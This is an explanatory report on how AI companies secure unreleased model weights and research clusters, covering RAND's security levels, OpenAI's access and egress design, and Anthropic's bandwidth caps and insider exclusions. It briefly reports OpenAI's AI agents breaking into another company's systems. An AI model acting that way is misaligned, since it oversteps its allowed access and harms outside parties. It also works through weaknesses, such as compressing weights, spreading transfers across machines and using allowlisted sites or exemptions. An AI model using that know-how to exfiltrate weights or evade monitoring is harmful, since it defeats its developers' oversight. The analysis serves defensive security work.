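# Security of Internal Research and Internal Deployment Environments at AI Labs

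## How unreleased models are used inside AI companies, and who can reach them

AI companies use their most capable models internally before selling them. Staff question a new model, test it, train it further and give it programming work, often for weeks or months, and some models never leave the company. *Internal deployment* means any use of a model by a company's staff or systems, whether or not the public can use the same model. A *research environment* consists of the clusters (large groups of linked computers), code, tools and accounts that staff use to train, test and modify models. *Production serving* means the systems that answer outside customers' requests to a released model.

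It is hard to tell from outside whether research environments protect models as well as production serving systems do. Companies publish little about the security of either, so part of the answer has to be inferred from how the work is done.

The time companies spend using a model internally before release varies. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch. It gives three weeks for GPT-5, but that covers only the time METR, an outside evaluator, had access before release, and the internal period may have been longer. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own, from 24 February 2026. The company announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, and then gave it only to selected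 cybersecurity partners.

Anthropic has an even stronger model, called Model 2, that it does not plan to release. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's staff use Model 2 heavily and that the company considers it a noticeable improvement on Claude Mythos 5 for many internal tasks. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates exploratory versions that it does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

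Much of what these models do involves the company's own research and systems. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) uses the term "privileged tasks" for this work, which covers AI research, machine learning engineering, generating training data, model evaluation, safety research and maintaining core infrastructure. A model doing these tasks, like the employee directing it, often has access to systems that customers cannot reach. According to Delaney and colleagues, these include training infrastructure, security controls, private code and model weights.

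Companies also keep models that they would not want outsiders to have. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, gives several examples. "Helpful-only" models lack the safeguards of the public version, and staff use them in safety evaluations. Researchers deliberately train "model organisms" to cheat or fake good behaviour so that they can study how this comes about. Other models get extra training on, say, biological data, to find the upper limit of a dangerous skill. According to the essay, some of these models may never go through the evaluations that would trigger stricter security, because nobody intends to release them.

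### Weights, and where the copies are

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer. RAND, an American research institute, focused its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* on them because they are the product of all the data, computing time and technique that went into training. The report cites a training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and puts the size of its weights in the terabytes. Someone who has the weights can produce a thousand tokens (about 750 words) for an estimated half a US cent or less. A thief would also need the architecture (the structure of the model before training), but RAND considers that harder to keep secret and thinks a thief might work it out from the weights.

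Routine work creates multiple copies of an unreleased model. The training cluster holds the current weights and saves snapshots at intervals so that a hardware failure does not wipe out the run. An evaluation job loads one of those snapshots and tests it. Fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of examples, produces a variant with its own weights. Staff who chat with the model or call it from their code send requests to an endpoint, a network address where the model accepts queries. The servers behind that endpoint hold another copy, and backups add more.

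*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a task force of engineers and security strategists, lists the jobs that need direct access to weights: training, inference (running the model), fine-tuning and the study of a model's internal workings. RAND treats model training, research on trained models and internal deployment as separate settings in which a company has to protect weights. RAND's "research environment" therefore excludes training, while this report's use of the term includes it.

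Outsiders cannot check this inventory against any company's real one. The nearest public equivalent, in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, groups models under names such as Claude Opus 4.6 without listing each variant, as *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out.

According to one account, copies of model weights have been kept in less guarded places. In *Security*, a talk given on 30 May 2025, Thiergart (2025) said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' hardware and laptops. She named no company, did not say whether the laptops were personal, and expected the practice to decline until weights stayed inside data centres. The talk is now sixteen months old, so this may have changed.

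Most employees never need a copy of a model's weights. RAND observes that most uses of a model do not require full read access to the weights, so a company can let staff use the model through software that returns answers without exposing them. Outsiders therefore learn little about how many employees could copy an unreleased model when a company reports that thousands use it.

### Production serving against the research environment

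Serving a model to customers requires few people close to the weights, because customers see only the model's answers and a fairly small group of engineers can run the servers. Research probably requires more, since fine-tuning, repairing a failed training run and studying a model's internals all bring people closer to the weights, though this is an inference from the nature of the work. The closest evidence is a disagreement among experts whom RAND interviewed. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company drastically cuts the number of authorised people, for instance to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. This suggests that companies usually authorised more people than that, at least in 2024. Delaney and colleagues want developers to tell regulators, in confidence, how many people have each level of access, which would settle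 the question for each company.

Research and serving systems differ more in the code they run than in the number of people with access. A serving system runs much the same programs all day, so a company can review each one and block everything else. Researchers write new code daily, borrow packages from public repositories and run half-finished experiments on large models. RAND wants any code with access to the weights to be simple and to use as little outside software as possible, which is hard to reconcile with ordinary research. This contrast, too, is mainly an inference, although Thiergart and colleagues provide some support for it. Their draft moves experiments run by AI models out of the enclosures that hold the weights, on the assumption that free experimentation is incompatible with direct access to weights.

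Production may well hold more copies of a model's weights than research does, because a popular product runs on many servers in many places, each with the weights loaded. But these are copies of one approved version, and one team can manage them in one way. Research copies differ from each other, and an old snapshot or variant can easily outlive the project that produced it. There is some documentation of this in Anthropic's statement to Axios about its many exploratory versions and in Thiergart's discussion of laptops. Stray copies matter because, as RAND points out, a thief needs only one less secure copy, even where protection is otherwise comprehensive.

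Outbound network traffic is probably controlled more loosely in research environments than on serving machines, though this is again an inference. Researchers fetch datasets and software packages and move snapshots between data centres, so a large illegitimate transfer is harder to notice among the routine ones. A serving machine mostly sends out short texts, so a terabyte leaving it ought to stand out.

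Production serving has to stay connected to the internet, but research in principle does not. RAND's design for its highest security level keeps weights on a completely isolated network except for production use, and RAND thinks companies need more research and development before they can serve customers at that level. Thiergart asked whether serving could continue at all under such protection. Research networks probably have looser controls than production networks today, but a company willing to pay for it could make them more secure than any public service can be.

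Research environments also change faster, which makes them harder to monitor. RAND recommends frequently comparing machines against a known-good configuration, which works best when that configuration rarely changes. Anomaly detection, software that flags departures from a user's or system's usual pattern, similarly works less well for researchers whose work changes every week. No published measurement supports this point. It is an inference from the nature of research, and Delaney and colleagues' description of the internal period as one of testing and iteration supports it only loosely.

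Delaney and colleagues regard internal models as distinctively risky, but they judge in a footnote that outsiders would likely find an internally deployed model no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder. They give no reason there, but one is that a model's snapshots and variants stay in the research environment after it enters production, so a release adds to the targets an attacker already had. Secrecy may also help a little. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, acknowledges that hiding a model's existence or capabilities gives some protection.

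The objection holds as a comparison between two models, but it doesn't establish which route an attacker would take to reach either of them. The reasoning about people, code and pace of change still suggests the research side. The objection also doesn't show that an unreleased model is safe. METR argues that the risk of theft begins as soon as a model exists, because its stored weights can still be stolen after a company switches off public service, forbids staff to use the model, or stops training it.

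### What an intruder can gain

An intruder may steal the model's weights, gain the ability to query it, or learn algorithmic secrets, and the damage differs a good deal among the three.

A company cannot revoke leaked model weights, and whoever holds them can train away the safeguards and run the model unmonitored. The defender's main advantage is the size of the weights. RAND expects terabyte-scale models to be easier to protect against copying than small files, which is the reasoning behind limits on outbound data.

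A company can cut off unauthorised query access once it notices it. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling firms, which supply human judgements for training, had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, the credential software uses to call a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that they used models outside their assigned work and that the key could reach Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took weights. Before access is cut off, someone with a key can still do harm by misusing the model or by collecting enough of its answers to train an imitation, a technique known as distillation. Thiergart and colleagues therefore count a model's outputs among the assets a company should protect.

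Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training and running models. Thiergart notes that they can amount to a couple of lines of code, and RAND makes a similar observation about a model's architecture, which an engineer can memorize. Far more people need to know these secrets than need the weights, and limits on outbound traffic do very little to stop them from leaking. Stealing a method is less immediately useful than stealing the weights, because turning it into a model takes computing power and data. But the knowledge speeds up a rival's research, and Thiergart adds that it helps an attacker plan sabotage. An intruder may not need access to a cluster to get it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that in 2023 a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about the company's technology.

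### The five Security Levels

Discussions of how well a company protects its models mostly use a scale from RAND. Its researchers interviewed experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, compiled 38 ways of stealing weights, and sorted attacking operations into five classes by their resources. Each Security Level (SL) describes a system that can hold off one of those classes:

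- **SL1:** amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and indiscriminate mass attacks.
- **SL2:** professionals who attack opportunistically, with moderate effort or no particular target.
- **SL3:** criminal syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees or industrial spies.
- **SL4:** most standard operations of leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies.
- **SL5:** plausibly, most top-priority operations of the most capable states.

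The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed deeply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. RAND itself concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5.

Published judgements put the leading companies around SL3. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some still much lower. She stressed that this was her own estimate and that no company states its level. (If some companies did have weights on laptops at that time, they had not reached even SL2, which requires weights to stay on servers.) About a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* placed leading companies broadly at SL3 and noted that Anthropic had adopted some measures closer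 to SL4. The essay draws on company documents and press accounts, and cites no audit.

The most telling evidence is a company's admission against its own interest, though it is second-hand. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on that report, says Anthropic designed its current protections to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. They are not designed to stop sophisticated insiders or states that can chain together unknown software flaws, and Anthropic's position is that no frontier developer, itself included, meets that higher standard. Because SL3 by definition covers insiders, the protections may fall a little short of it, depending on how sophisticated an insider must be before Anthropic excludes them.

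These judgements each cover a whole company and don't separate research from production, so they cannot show whether research is less secure. They may even hide a gap, because by RAND's reasoning about stray copies, a company whose public service meets SL3 but whose research cluster meets only SL2 counts as SL2 overall.

### Leaks on record

The weights of at least two notable models have leaked, and neither leak is known to have come from a research environment. RAND counted "at least one known case (and arguably two)" in which the weights of one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing news reports about Meta in March 2023 and Mistral in January 2024. Meta had shared its LLaMA model with outside researchers who applied for it, and within days somebody posted the files online. The Mistral model circulated under the name Miqu, and the company's chief executive blamed an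 employee of a customer with early access. These cases show that a company cannot recall leaked weights. They are not evidence of how well a company's own clusters keep intruders out, because both leaks reportedly came from outsiders who had been given the files.

Developers of closed models do not share the weights with anyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of such weights as of December 2025. It did note other intrusions at leading AI companies, including one into Microsoft's email systems.

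That absence is weak evidence of safety. According to RAND, most state-backed intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of top-tier state attacks they knew of never became public. The LLaMA and Miqu leaks became known because somebody posted the files where anyone could download them. An intelligence service that had copied a model from a research cluster would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

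## OpenAI's published design for its research clusters

OpenAI described the protections around its research supercomputers in some detail in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, published on 5 June 2024, and called it a snapshot of features that would evolve. Some of those features have since changed. The 2024 design ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, but OpenAI's later job advertisement, *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform*, mentions protecting weights "across multiple cloud environments". OpenAI also tightened security on its research clusters in the summer of 2026, after its AI agents broke into another company's systems.

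### Why research is a distinct problem

OpenAI explained that experiments require diverse, quickly changing workloads (the programs running on a cluster). A former OpenAI engineer quoted by Willison (2025) said the company's main code repository held code ranging from large-scale libraries by people with ten years at Google to throwaway notebooks by new PhDs.

This variety makes it impractical to use allowlisting (permitting only listed programs or destinations) on the experiments themselves. Permissions are also hard to keep current, because the access that suited a researcher's last project may be wrong for the next one. The easy remedy is to give everyone broad access and leave it in place.

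OpenAI wanted to protect model weights and algorithmic secrets while giving researchers enough access to work efficiently. Its design mostly controls who can start an experiment, what the experiment can access and where it can send data. OpenAI said that several people review changes to the infrastructure, but it described no comparable review of the experiments themselves.

A researcher's request to fine-tune an unreleased model could be compromised by a thief who has her laptop, someone who has stolen her password, a malicious colleague, or a malicious program inside her job. OpenAI did not say which of these threats each control should stop, so the judgements below are inferences from how the controls work.

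### From login to a role

OpenAI first verified researchers' identities with Entra ID, Microsoft's service for managing accounts, which can require extra proof when a login looks risky and can flag unusual logins. Staff reached the research environment through a VPN, an encrypted connection into a private network.

These checks work best against somebody who has a user's password and tries it from an unfamiliar machine. They do less against somebody who has copied her login token, the data that shows she has already passed the check and saves her from entering the password again. A locked laptop is probably of little use to a thief, but one stolen while she is logged in may let him pass as her. OpenAI did not describe how it protected laptops. The login checks do nothing against a malicious colleague, who logs in as himself, or against a malicious program in a running job, which does not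 need to log in as a person.

After logging in, a researcher still needs a role to access the weights. A role is a named bundle of permissions, such as the right to read one storage area. OpenAI built a service called AccessManager to assign roles. The researcher searches for the resource she wants, and a language model, GPT-4 at the time, suggests roles that would give her access. OpenAI's reason for using a model was that people who can't find the right narrow role tend to ask for a broad one. The model cannot grant roles itself. The researcher checks its suggestion when making the request, and approvers check it again if the role requires approval.

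AccessManager then sends the request to the approvers whom the company's policy names for that resource. Storage that contains model weights requires multi-party authorization, meaning that more than one person has to approve. The grant expires after a set time unless she renews it. The alternative is standing privilege, access that stays on after the task is over. The difference can be large. If forty researchers each need the weights for one week in eight, expiring grants leave about five accounts with access on a typical day, against forty with standing privilege. (These numbers are made up for illustration, as OpenAI published none.)

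Expiry and approval are the strongest part of the design against a stolen credential. A thief who takes over a researcher's account between projects has no access to weights and must request it from colleagues, who may question the request. A malicious employee without a plausible need for the weights faces the same obstacle. But a thief who takes over the account during an active grant gets the access that comes with it, and a malicious employee whose job requires the weights will get approval. Much also depends on details that OpenAI left out, including how long a grant lasts, how easily staff can renew it and how many people must approve it, since a year-long grant that renews with one click is close to standing privilege.

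### Running the job and loading the weights

The researcher now submits her job to Kubernetes, software that spreads programs across many machines. Kubernetes runs each program in a container, which packages it with the files it needs and separates it from other programs. OpenAI also used roles here to give users and jobs only the permissions they needed within the cluster. Before a job starts, an admission controller checks it against a security baseline that limits the job's privileges on the machine and its network access.

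Ordinary containers share the host machine's operating system, so a flaw in that system can let a malicious program out. OpenAI therefore added gVisor for "some higher-risk tasks", which puts another layer of software between the program and the operating system. An isolated environment for running untrusted code is called a sandbox. OpenAI's wording suggests that most research jobs in 2024 ran without this extra layer. In August 2026 OpenAI began requiring stronger isolation for workloads that run untrusted code, including code written by models, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

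These measures are aimed mainly at compromised jobs. If the researcher installs a software package containing hidden malicious code, the code runs with her job's permissions. The cluster's rules make it harder for the code to take over the machine or interfere with other people's jobs. OpenAI also kept passwords and keys in a store that only authorised users and workloads could open, so the code should find fewer of them elsewhere. The code can still read anything her job is allowed to read, including the model's weights if the job is fine-tuning a model.

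To load the weights, the job must pass the storage controls. OpenAI required authentication and authorisation through Azure and connected the storage to its own environment by private link, which keeps the traffic off the public internet. An outsider with a stolen credential would therefore probably also need a way into the company's network, which a malicious insider with a current access grant already has.

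OpenAI's description does not rule out that a researcher with a valid grant could have copied the weights from storage to her own laptop. Thiergart's remark about weights on laptops named no company, but it makes the question worth asking. The cluster's controls do little to protect a copy that has left the cluster.

### Getting data out

A malicious program that has reached the weights must still get them out of the network. Egress controls are rules on what data may leave a network, where it may go, and how fast. OpenAI blocked all outbound connections except those to listed destinations. It used private links to reach outside services where it could, so that fewer internet addresses had to be on the list.

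Default denial is a strong defence against the compromised job, because most malicious code tries to send what it finds to a server that the attacker controls. It also stops a colleague who tries this from a terminal. The weak point is the list of permitted addresses. If it includes a popular site for sharing code or files, an attacker can open an account on that site and send the data there. OpenAI did not publish its list, and it did not mention limiting how much data can leave, the approach Anthropic took in 2025.

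The remaining defence is detection, for which OpenAI said it had a "mosaic" of controls whose details it was deliberately withholding. This is reasonable, since publishing what triggers an alarm helps people avoid triggering it, but it hides the part of the design that matters most against an insider with valid approval, whom hardly anything else would stop. The approval system probably helps by recording who asked for what, and OpenAI listed auditability among its aims for access management. Two years later, in its August 2026 announcement, OpenAI wrote that it was still improving its ability to collect and monitor security logs.

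### Changing the rules

An attacker could avoid many of these obstacles by editing the rules behind them, for instance by adding an address to the list of permitted destinations. OpenAI kept its infrastructure configuration as code, which an automated pipeline tested and applied. It restricted who could create or trigger such pipelines, partly because they hold secrets, and required several people to approve new code before it reached the deployment branch, the version that goes live. The pipeline enforced the expected configuration at every change, usually several times a day. A single malicious engineer would therefore have trouble loosening a rule unnoticed, and the pipeline might undo an unauthorised manual change the same day.

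OpenAI wrote that research sometimes makes exceptions to these protections vital, with other controls to compensate, but did not say how many exceptions it had granted or for which projects. It also introduced its list of protections for weights with the words "may include", so some measures may not have applied everywhere.

There is also no public independent assessment of how well the design worked. OpenAI said that its own red team (staff who play the attacker) and an outside security consultancy had tested the research environment, but it published no results. It was still looking for a suitable compliance standard, because existing ones did not fit the protection of model weights.

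### The 2025 compartmentalisation

In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing unnamed people close to OpenAI, that the company had overhauled its security. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, which reproduces the opening of the article, OpenAI had been strengthening its defences since 2024 and accelerated that work after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a rival model in January 2025.

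The main change was a practice called tenting, in which only staff admitted to a project could see its code and data. Tenting also restricted conversation. For example, staff could discuss o1, a model codenamed Strawberry, only with others who had clearance, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. OpenAI also introduced fingerprint scans for sensitive areas and physically disconnected parts of its infrastructure from outside networks, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025).

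These accounts all draw on one *Financial Times* article, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. OpenAI's reply did not settle the details. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* quotes a spokesperson saying the company was investing heavily in security and privacy, and reports that OpenAI denied responding to any specific breach. None of these outlets reported that OpenAI disputed the measures.

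OpenAI already had a policy of denying outbound connections by default in its research environment in June 2024, so the 2025 report probably describes a stricter version or an extension to other internal systems. Tenting added more, because the 2024 design focused on weights and barely covered who could read about or discuss a method. Neither measure does much to prevent distillation, which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of, because anyone can collect a model's outputs through the public service.

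Tenting made daily work harder. "It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing," one person told the *Financial Times*, as quoted by SiliconANGLE. The same person said the company later gave more people access to the projects they needed without admitting them to others. SiliconANGLE also reported slower development and more difficult collaboration between teams, but nobody published a measurement of the delay.

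### What stayed open

OpenAI apparently did not compartmentalise all of its code. A November 2026 Reuters investigation, which NDTV published as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, cited five people familiar with the company's practices. They said that OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, and that anybody with access could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Three of them said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools such as the sandboxes in which researchers test new models. Staff often modified these tools, and the changes were not always checked.

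OpenAI answered that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access, that the shared repository contains neither weights nor critical details of its models, and that it now reviews its tools regularly. This is the company's own account, but in it OpenAI confirms that it compartmentalises some projects.

Hacktron AI, an outside security firm, said that in July 2026 three of its researchers took over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and used them to get into some internal systems, including the shared repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks. The researchers do not appear to have reached any weights, which is consistent with the 2024 design, where approvals and storage controls protect weights even after an attacker has taken over an account. The code they reached had weaker protection.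 OpenAI's comment on the shared repository suggests that the loss was limited, but code can reveal how a company works.

Some leaks don't pass through any computer the company controls. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in 2026 because it suspected them of using Signal, a private messaging app, to pass information about the internal designs of its models to an outside researcher, according to Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. To investigate, the security team asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones.

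## Anthropic's limits on moving model weights out of its systems

OpenAI's published design restricts where data from its research clusters can go. Anthropic also restricts how much data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. This limit slows theft even if the thief has found a permitted destination.

Anthropic introduced the limit in May 2025 as part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a tier of safeguards in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for matching safeguards to what its models can do. ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 belong to separate scales. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections*, the company applied the tier to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before it had determined whether the model needed it. By February 2026, it considered ASL-3 necessary for its main models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

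### The controls around the weights

In its full account from May 2025, Anthropic mentioned more than 100 new controls and described four in some detail. Nine months later, its *Risk Report* (2026) listed ten "notable" controls. Anthropic published another risk report in August 2026, so some items on that list may have changed.

Several of the ten measures make it harder to take over an employee's account. Staff log in with hardware keys, physical devices that work only with the genuine website, so a fake login page can't collect a usable login. Only devices that Anthropic manages can log in to systems containing weights. Sensitive systems also reject requests from outside approved network locations, which should make a stolen login token useless on the thief's computer. Users of privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. OpenAI's 2024 description covered stolen tokens in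 much less detail.

Anthropic also uses allowlisting on staff devices. *Closing the AI Security Gap* counts this as an SL4 measure, a level above the company's overall standing. In 2025, Anthropic claimed only that allowlisting and its device monitoring software together block "less sophisticated malware". Approved software often includes tools that run scripts, such as Python, and a malicious script may run inside one of them unless the company restricts scripts separately. Anthropic describes allowlisting only for staff devices, not for the clusters where researchers run new code every day.

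To access the weights themselves, an employee must log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The access expires automatically. This closely resembles OpenAI's system. Anthropic withheld part of its 2026 description for public safety, and it has not published how long access lasts, who may approve it or how often approvers refuse.

Approval can become a habit, and Anthropic has some evidence of this from a different task. Claude Code, its coding agent, usually asks staff to approve commands that are not on a permitted list. Anthropic judged that this review was weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task, probably because reviewers almost never see anything malicious and so stop being careful. Approvers may well look harder at requests for weights, which are presumably rarer and more serious, but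 nearly all of those requests will be legitimate too.

Anthropic segments its network by sensitivity, so an attacker who breaks into an office system cannot move directly to the machines that hold weights. It also blocks anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside its own perimeter. The bandwidth cap partly depends on this rule, because a copy between two storage accounts at the same cloud provider may never cross the link where the cap applies.

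All of this is Anthropic's own account. Outside auditors examined the initial ASL-3 design, and Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that they had made important suggestions for improving it, but the company did not publish their findings. It reported that 5.2% of its employees then worked in security or closely related roles, at the low end of the 5 to 10% that its policy expected.

### What a bandwidth cap does to a thief

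The time needed to copy a model is its size divided by the speed of the connection. A model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Copying it at one gigabit a second takes about 2.2 hours. Links inside data centres are often much faster, and at 100 gigabits a second the copy takes 80 seconds. Under a cap of one gigabyte a day on outgoing data, it takes 1,000 days.

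Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte". At one gigabyte a day, a thief would need more than eight years to copy three terabytes.

A thief can shorten these times by shrinking the file first. Engineers routinely store weights with fewer digits so that models run more cheaply, a technique called quantisation. Copying time falls in proportion to file size, as these figures for a trillion-parameter model show:

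| Storage per parameter | File size | At 1 gigabit a second | Cap of 100 gigabytes a day | Cap of 1 gigabyte a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 bytes | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 20 days | 2,000 days |
| 1 byte | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 10 days | 1,000 days |
| Half a byte | 500 gigabytes | 1.1 hours | 5 days | 500 days |
| A quarter of a byte | 250 gigabytes | 33 minutes | 2.5 days | 250 days |

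Quantisation reduces a model's quality somewhat, and the loss usually becomes serious towards the bottom of the table, but a thief may accept a worse model. Ordinary compression, as in zip files, keeps every digit and probably saves much less space, because the digits of trained weights look close to random. Compression therefore does not defeat a very low cap, but under a loose one it can cut the transfer time from a week and a half to a weekend.

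The cap gives the company time to notice the theft, so the right level depends on how long an intruder can go undetected. Suppose the weights take up S gigabytes, and a thief can compress them by a factor of k and work unnoticed for D days. The daily cap must be below S ÷ (k × D) to keep him from finishing. For a one-terabyte model and fourfold compression, the limit is about 8 gigabytes a day if he goes unnoticed for 30 days, and about 0.7 gigabytes a day if he goes unnoticed for a year. RAND observes that most state-backed intrusions go undiscovered for years, which suggests planning for the longer period, at least against states. A thief who uses the whole allowance every day should be easier to spot than one who sits quietly in the network. If he uses only half of it, he needs twice as long.

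The cap also has to apply to the total sent by all machines. If each machine may send out one gigabyte a day, a thief who controls a hundred of them can remove a terabyte in ten days, or in two and a half days if the data is first compressed fourfold.

Slow copying also makes a stolen model less useful to some thieves. A rival company that needs three years to copy a model gets an outdated one. The delay matters less to someone who wants help with a biological weapon, because the model can still do whatever it could do when the copying began.

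Anthropic has not published its cap, so outsiders cannot place it in the table. In May 2025 Anthropic called the control "preliminary" and said it expected the limits to become low enough over time to make undetected theft very difficult, which suggests they were not yet that low. In February 2026 it claimed only that the restrictions make a large theft more time-consuming and easier to detect, which would be true of either cap in the table.

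### Why research traffic makes low caps hard

A low cap suits a single serving machine quite well. A token of text takes up roughly four bytes, so a machine producing 1,000 tokens a second sends out about 350 megabytes a day, which fits under a cap of one gigabyte. A thousand such machines send out 350 gigabytes between them, however, so the company could hold each machine to a low limit but not the whole service. (These figures, like the others in this part, are illustrative.)

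Research traffic is larger and less regular. Researchers who study how a model works often record its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. If one layer of a model produces 10,000 numbers per token at two bytes each, recordings for a million tokens take up 20 gigabytes. Sending them to another system would use up a one-gigabyte daily allowance for nearly three weeks. Staff also export logs, charts, datasets and test results. If 2,000 people each move 100 megabytes a day out of the protected systems, the cap has to allow 200 gigabytes a day. Someone could then move a one-terabyte model out in five days, or in a little over one day after fourfold compression.

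Snapshots are even harder to cap, because a team that trains in one data centre and evaluates in another may need to move a terabyte between them every day, which no useful cap would permit. The company can draw the protected boundary around both sites so that this transfer does not count as leaving. But a bigger boundary contains more people and machines, so a thief inside it has more places to start from.

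Bringing the researchers' tools inside the boundary is cleaner, because only small results then need to leave, but it takes engineering work and makes research less convenient. It is quicker to exempt the project that needs it, but a thief has good reason to look for exemptions. Anthropic's list of further work in May 2025 began with "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", so its controls had exceptions at the time, but it did not say whether the cap had any.

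Somebody also has to keep track of how the exemptions add up. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) modelled a generic developer from the published safety policies of several AI companies. It found plenty of detail about the systems that enforce rules but much less about who writes the rules. Code review checks each change separately, so nobody may notice the combined effect. Twenty individually reasonable increases to a bandwidth cap, for example, could together leave it too high to protect anything. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have somebody in charge of this without saying so publicly.

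Anthropic reported that setting up the cap also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks, because it had to work out how data was leaving its internal systems. Other AI companies would probably learn something similar, since few of them have had a reason to map this traffic before.

### Network rules and hardware limits

Anthropic enforces its cap at the network level. *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that RAND's SL4 calls for enforcement in hardware, but treats Anthropic's version as progress towards that.

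A network-level limit is typically a software rule, such as a setting in a firewall or a cloud provider's control panel. Administrators can change it in minutes, which is convenient when a project needs to move a large dataset. An attacker who takes over an administrator's account can change it just as quickly, or exempt a single machine and leave the rest of the rule looking normal.

A hardware limit puts a physical device on the only route out, and the device cannot pass data faster than a fixed rate. In the strictest version, nobody can raise that rate remotely, so an attacker who controls every computer inside the boundary still needs the 1,000 days. Anthropic wanted its cap to work in a similar situation, where an intruder has already compromised much of the company. A software limit works there only if the intruder has not also compromised the systems that enforce it.

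Hardware enforcement is difficult for a company that rents its computers. Anthropic offers its models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and it presumably cannot install devices in their data centres without their agreement. Enforcement may become easier because Anthropic is building its own data centres (Anthropic, 2026). In October it added the physical security of these data centres to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety and security goals, but it has not announced a hardware cap. Physical security also matters because a bandwidth cap does not stop somebody from carrying a storage drive out of the building.

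### Who the controls leave out

Under the policy in force when Anthropic activated ASL-3, the standard was meant to protect against criminal groups, hacktivists, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and states that use broad, untargeted techniques. It deliberately excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, along with about ten other groups with state-like resources. A leading AI company is an obvious specific target, so the standard probably excludes most of the state attacks that matter.

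That version, 2.2, took effect on 14 May 2025, shortly before the company activated ASL-3 the same month. According to Anthropic's summary of the change, the previous version had excluded only insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 also excluded "sophisticated" insiders, whom a footnote defines as people who have persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access to them.

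The definition classifies employees as sophisticated or basic insiders by whether they can request access to the weights, regardless of their technical skill. The standard covers only basic insiders, so it excludes the employees who would find theft easiest. This exclusion probably affects research more than production, because research seems to need more people with access to the weights. Anthropic has not published how many employees may request access, so the size of the excluded group is unknown.

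Critics of the change also argue that the excluded group extends beyond Anthropic's staff. Cloud companies run the machines that host its models, and some of them build competing models. If their executives can authorise access to those machines, they may count as sophisticated insiders, and the standard would then not cover a theft they order. Defenders answer that a cloud company caught stealing a customer's model would lose far more than it gained. They add that Anthropic would still treat such a theft as a security incident, and that the standard still covers theft by cloud staff who can touch the machines but have no authorised access to weights. The critics seem to read the text correctly, even if such a theft is unlikely. Anthropic requires its cloud partners to have their own insider protections and access approvals.

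Anthropic's reasons for the exclusions have changed. In 2025 it left out targeted state attacks because it expected further tests to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase those attackers' ability to do harm. That reasoning makes some sense for a state that already employs weapons scientists, but little for an employee, who could sell the weights to anyone. In the footnote, Anthropic gave no such reason for leaving out insiders and only promised stronger protections as it prepared for higher security levels. In February 2026 it gave a plainer reason for leaving out both groups, saying that defending against them would take more investment in security than it had yet made.

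Anthropic does not claim that these controls are enough to stop the attackers it excludes, but those attackers still have to get past them. Such an insider, even with approved access, needs a colleague's consent for each new grant of access, and the bandwidth cap slows his copying as much as an outsider's unless he gets an exemption. Detecting him is a separate problem because much of what he does looks like normal work.

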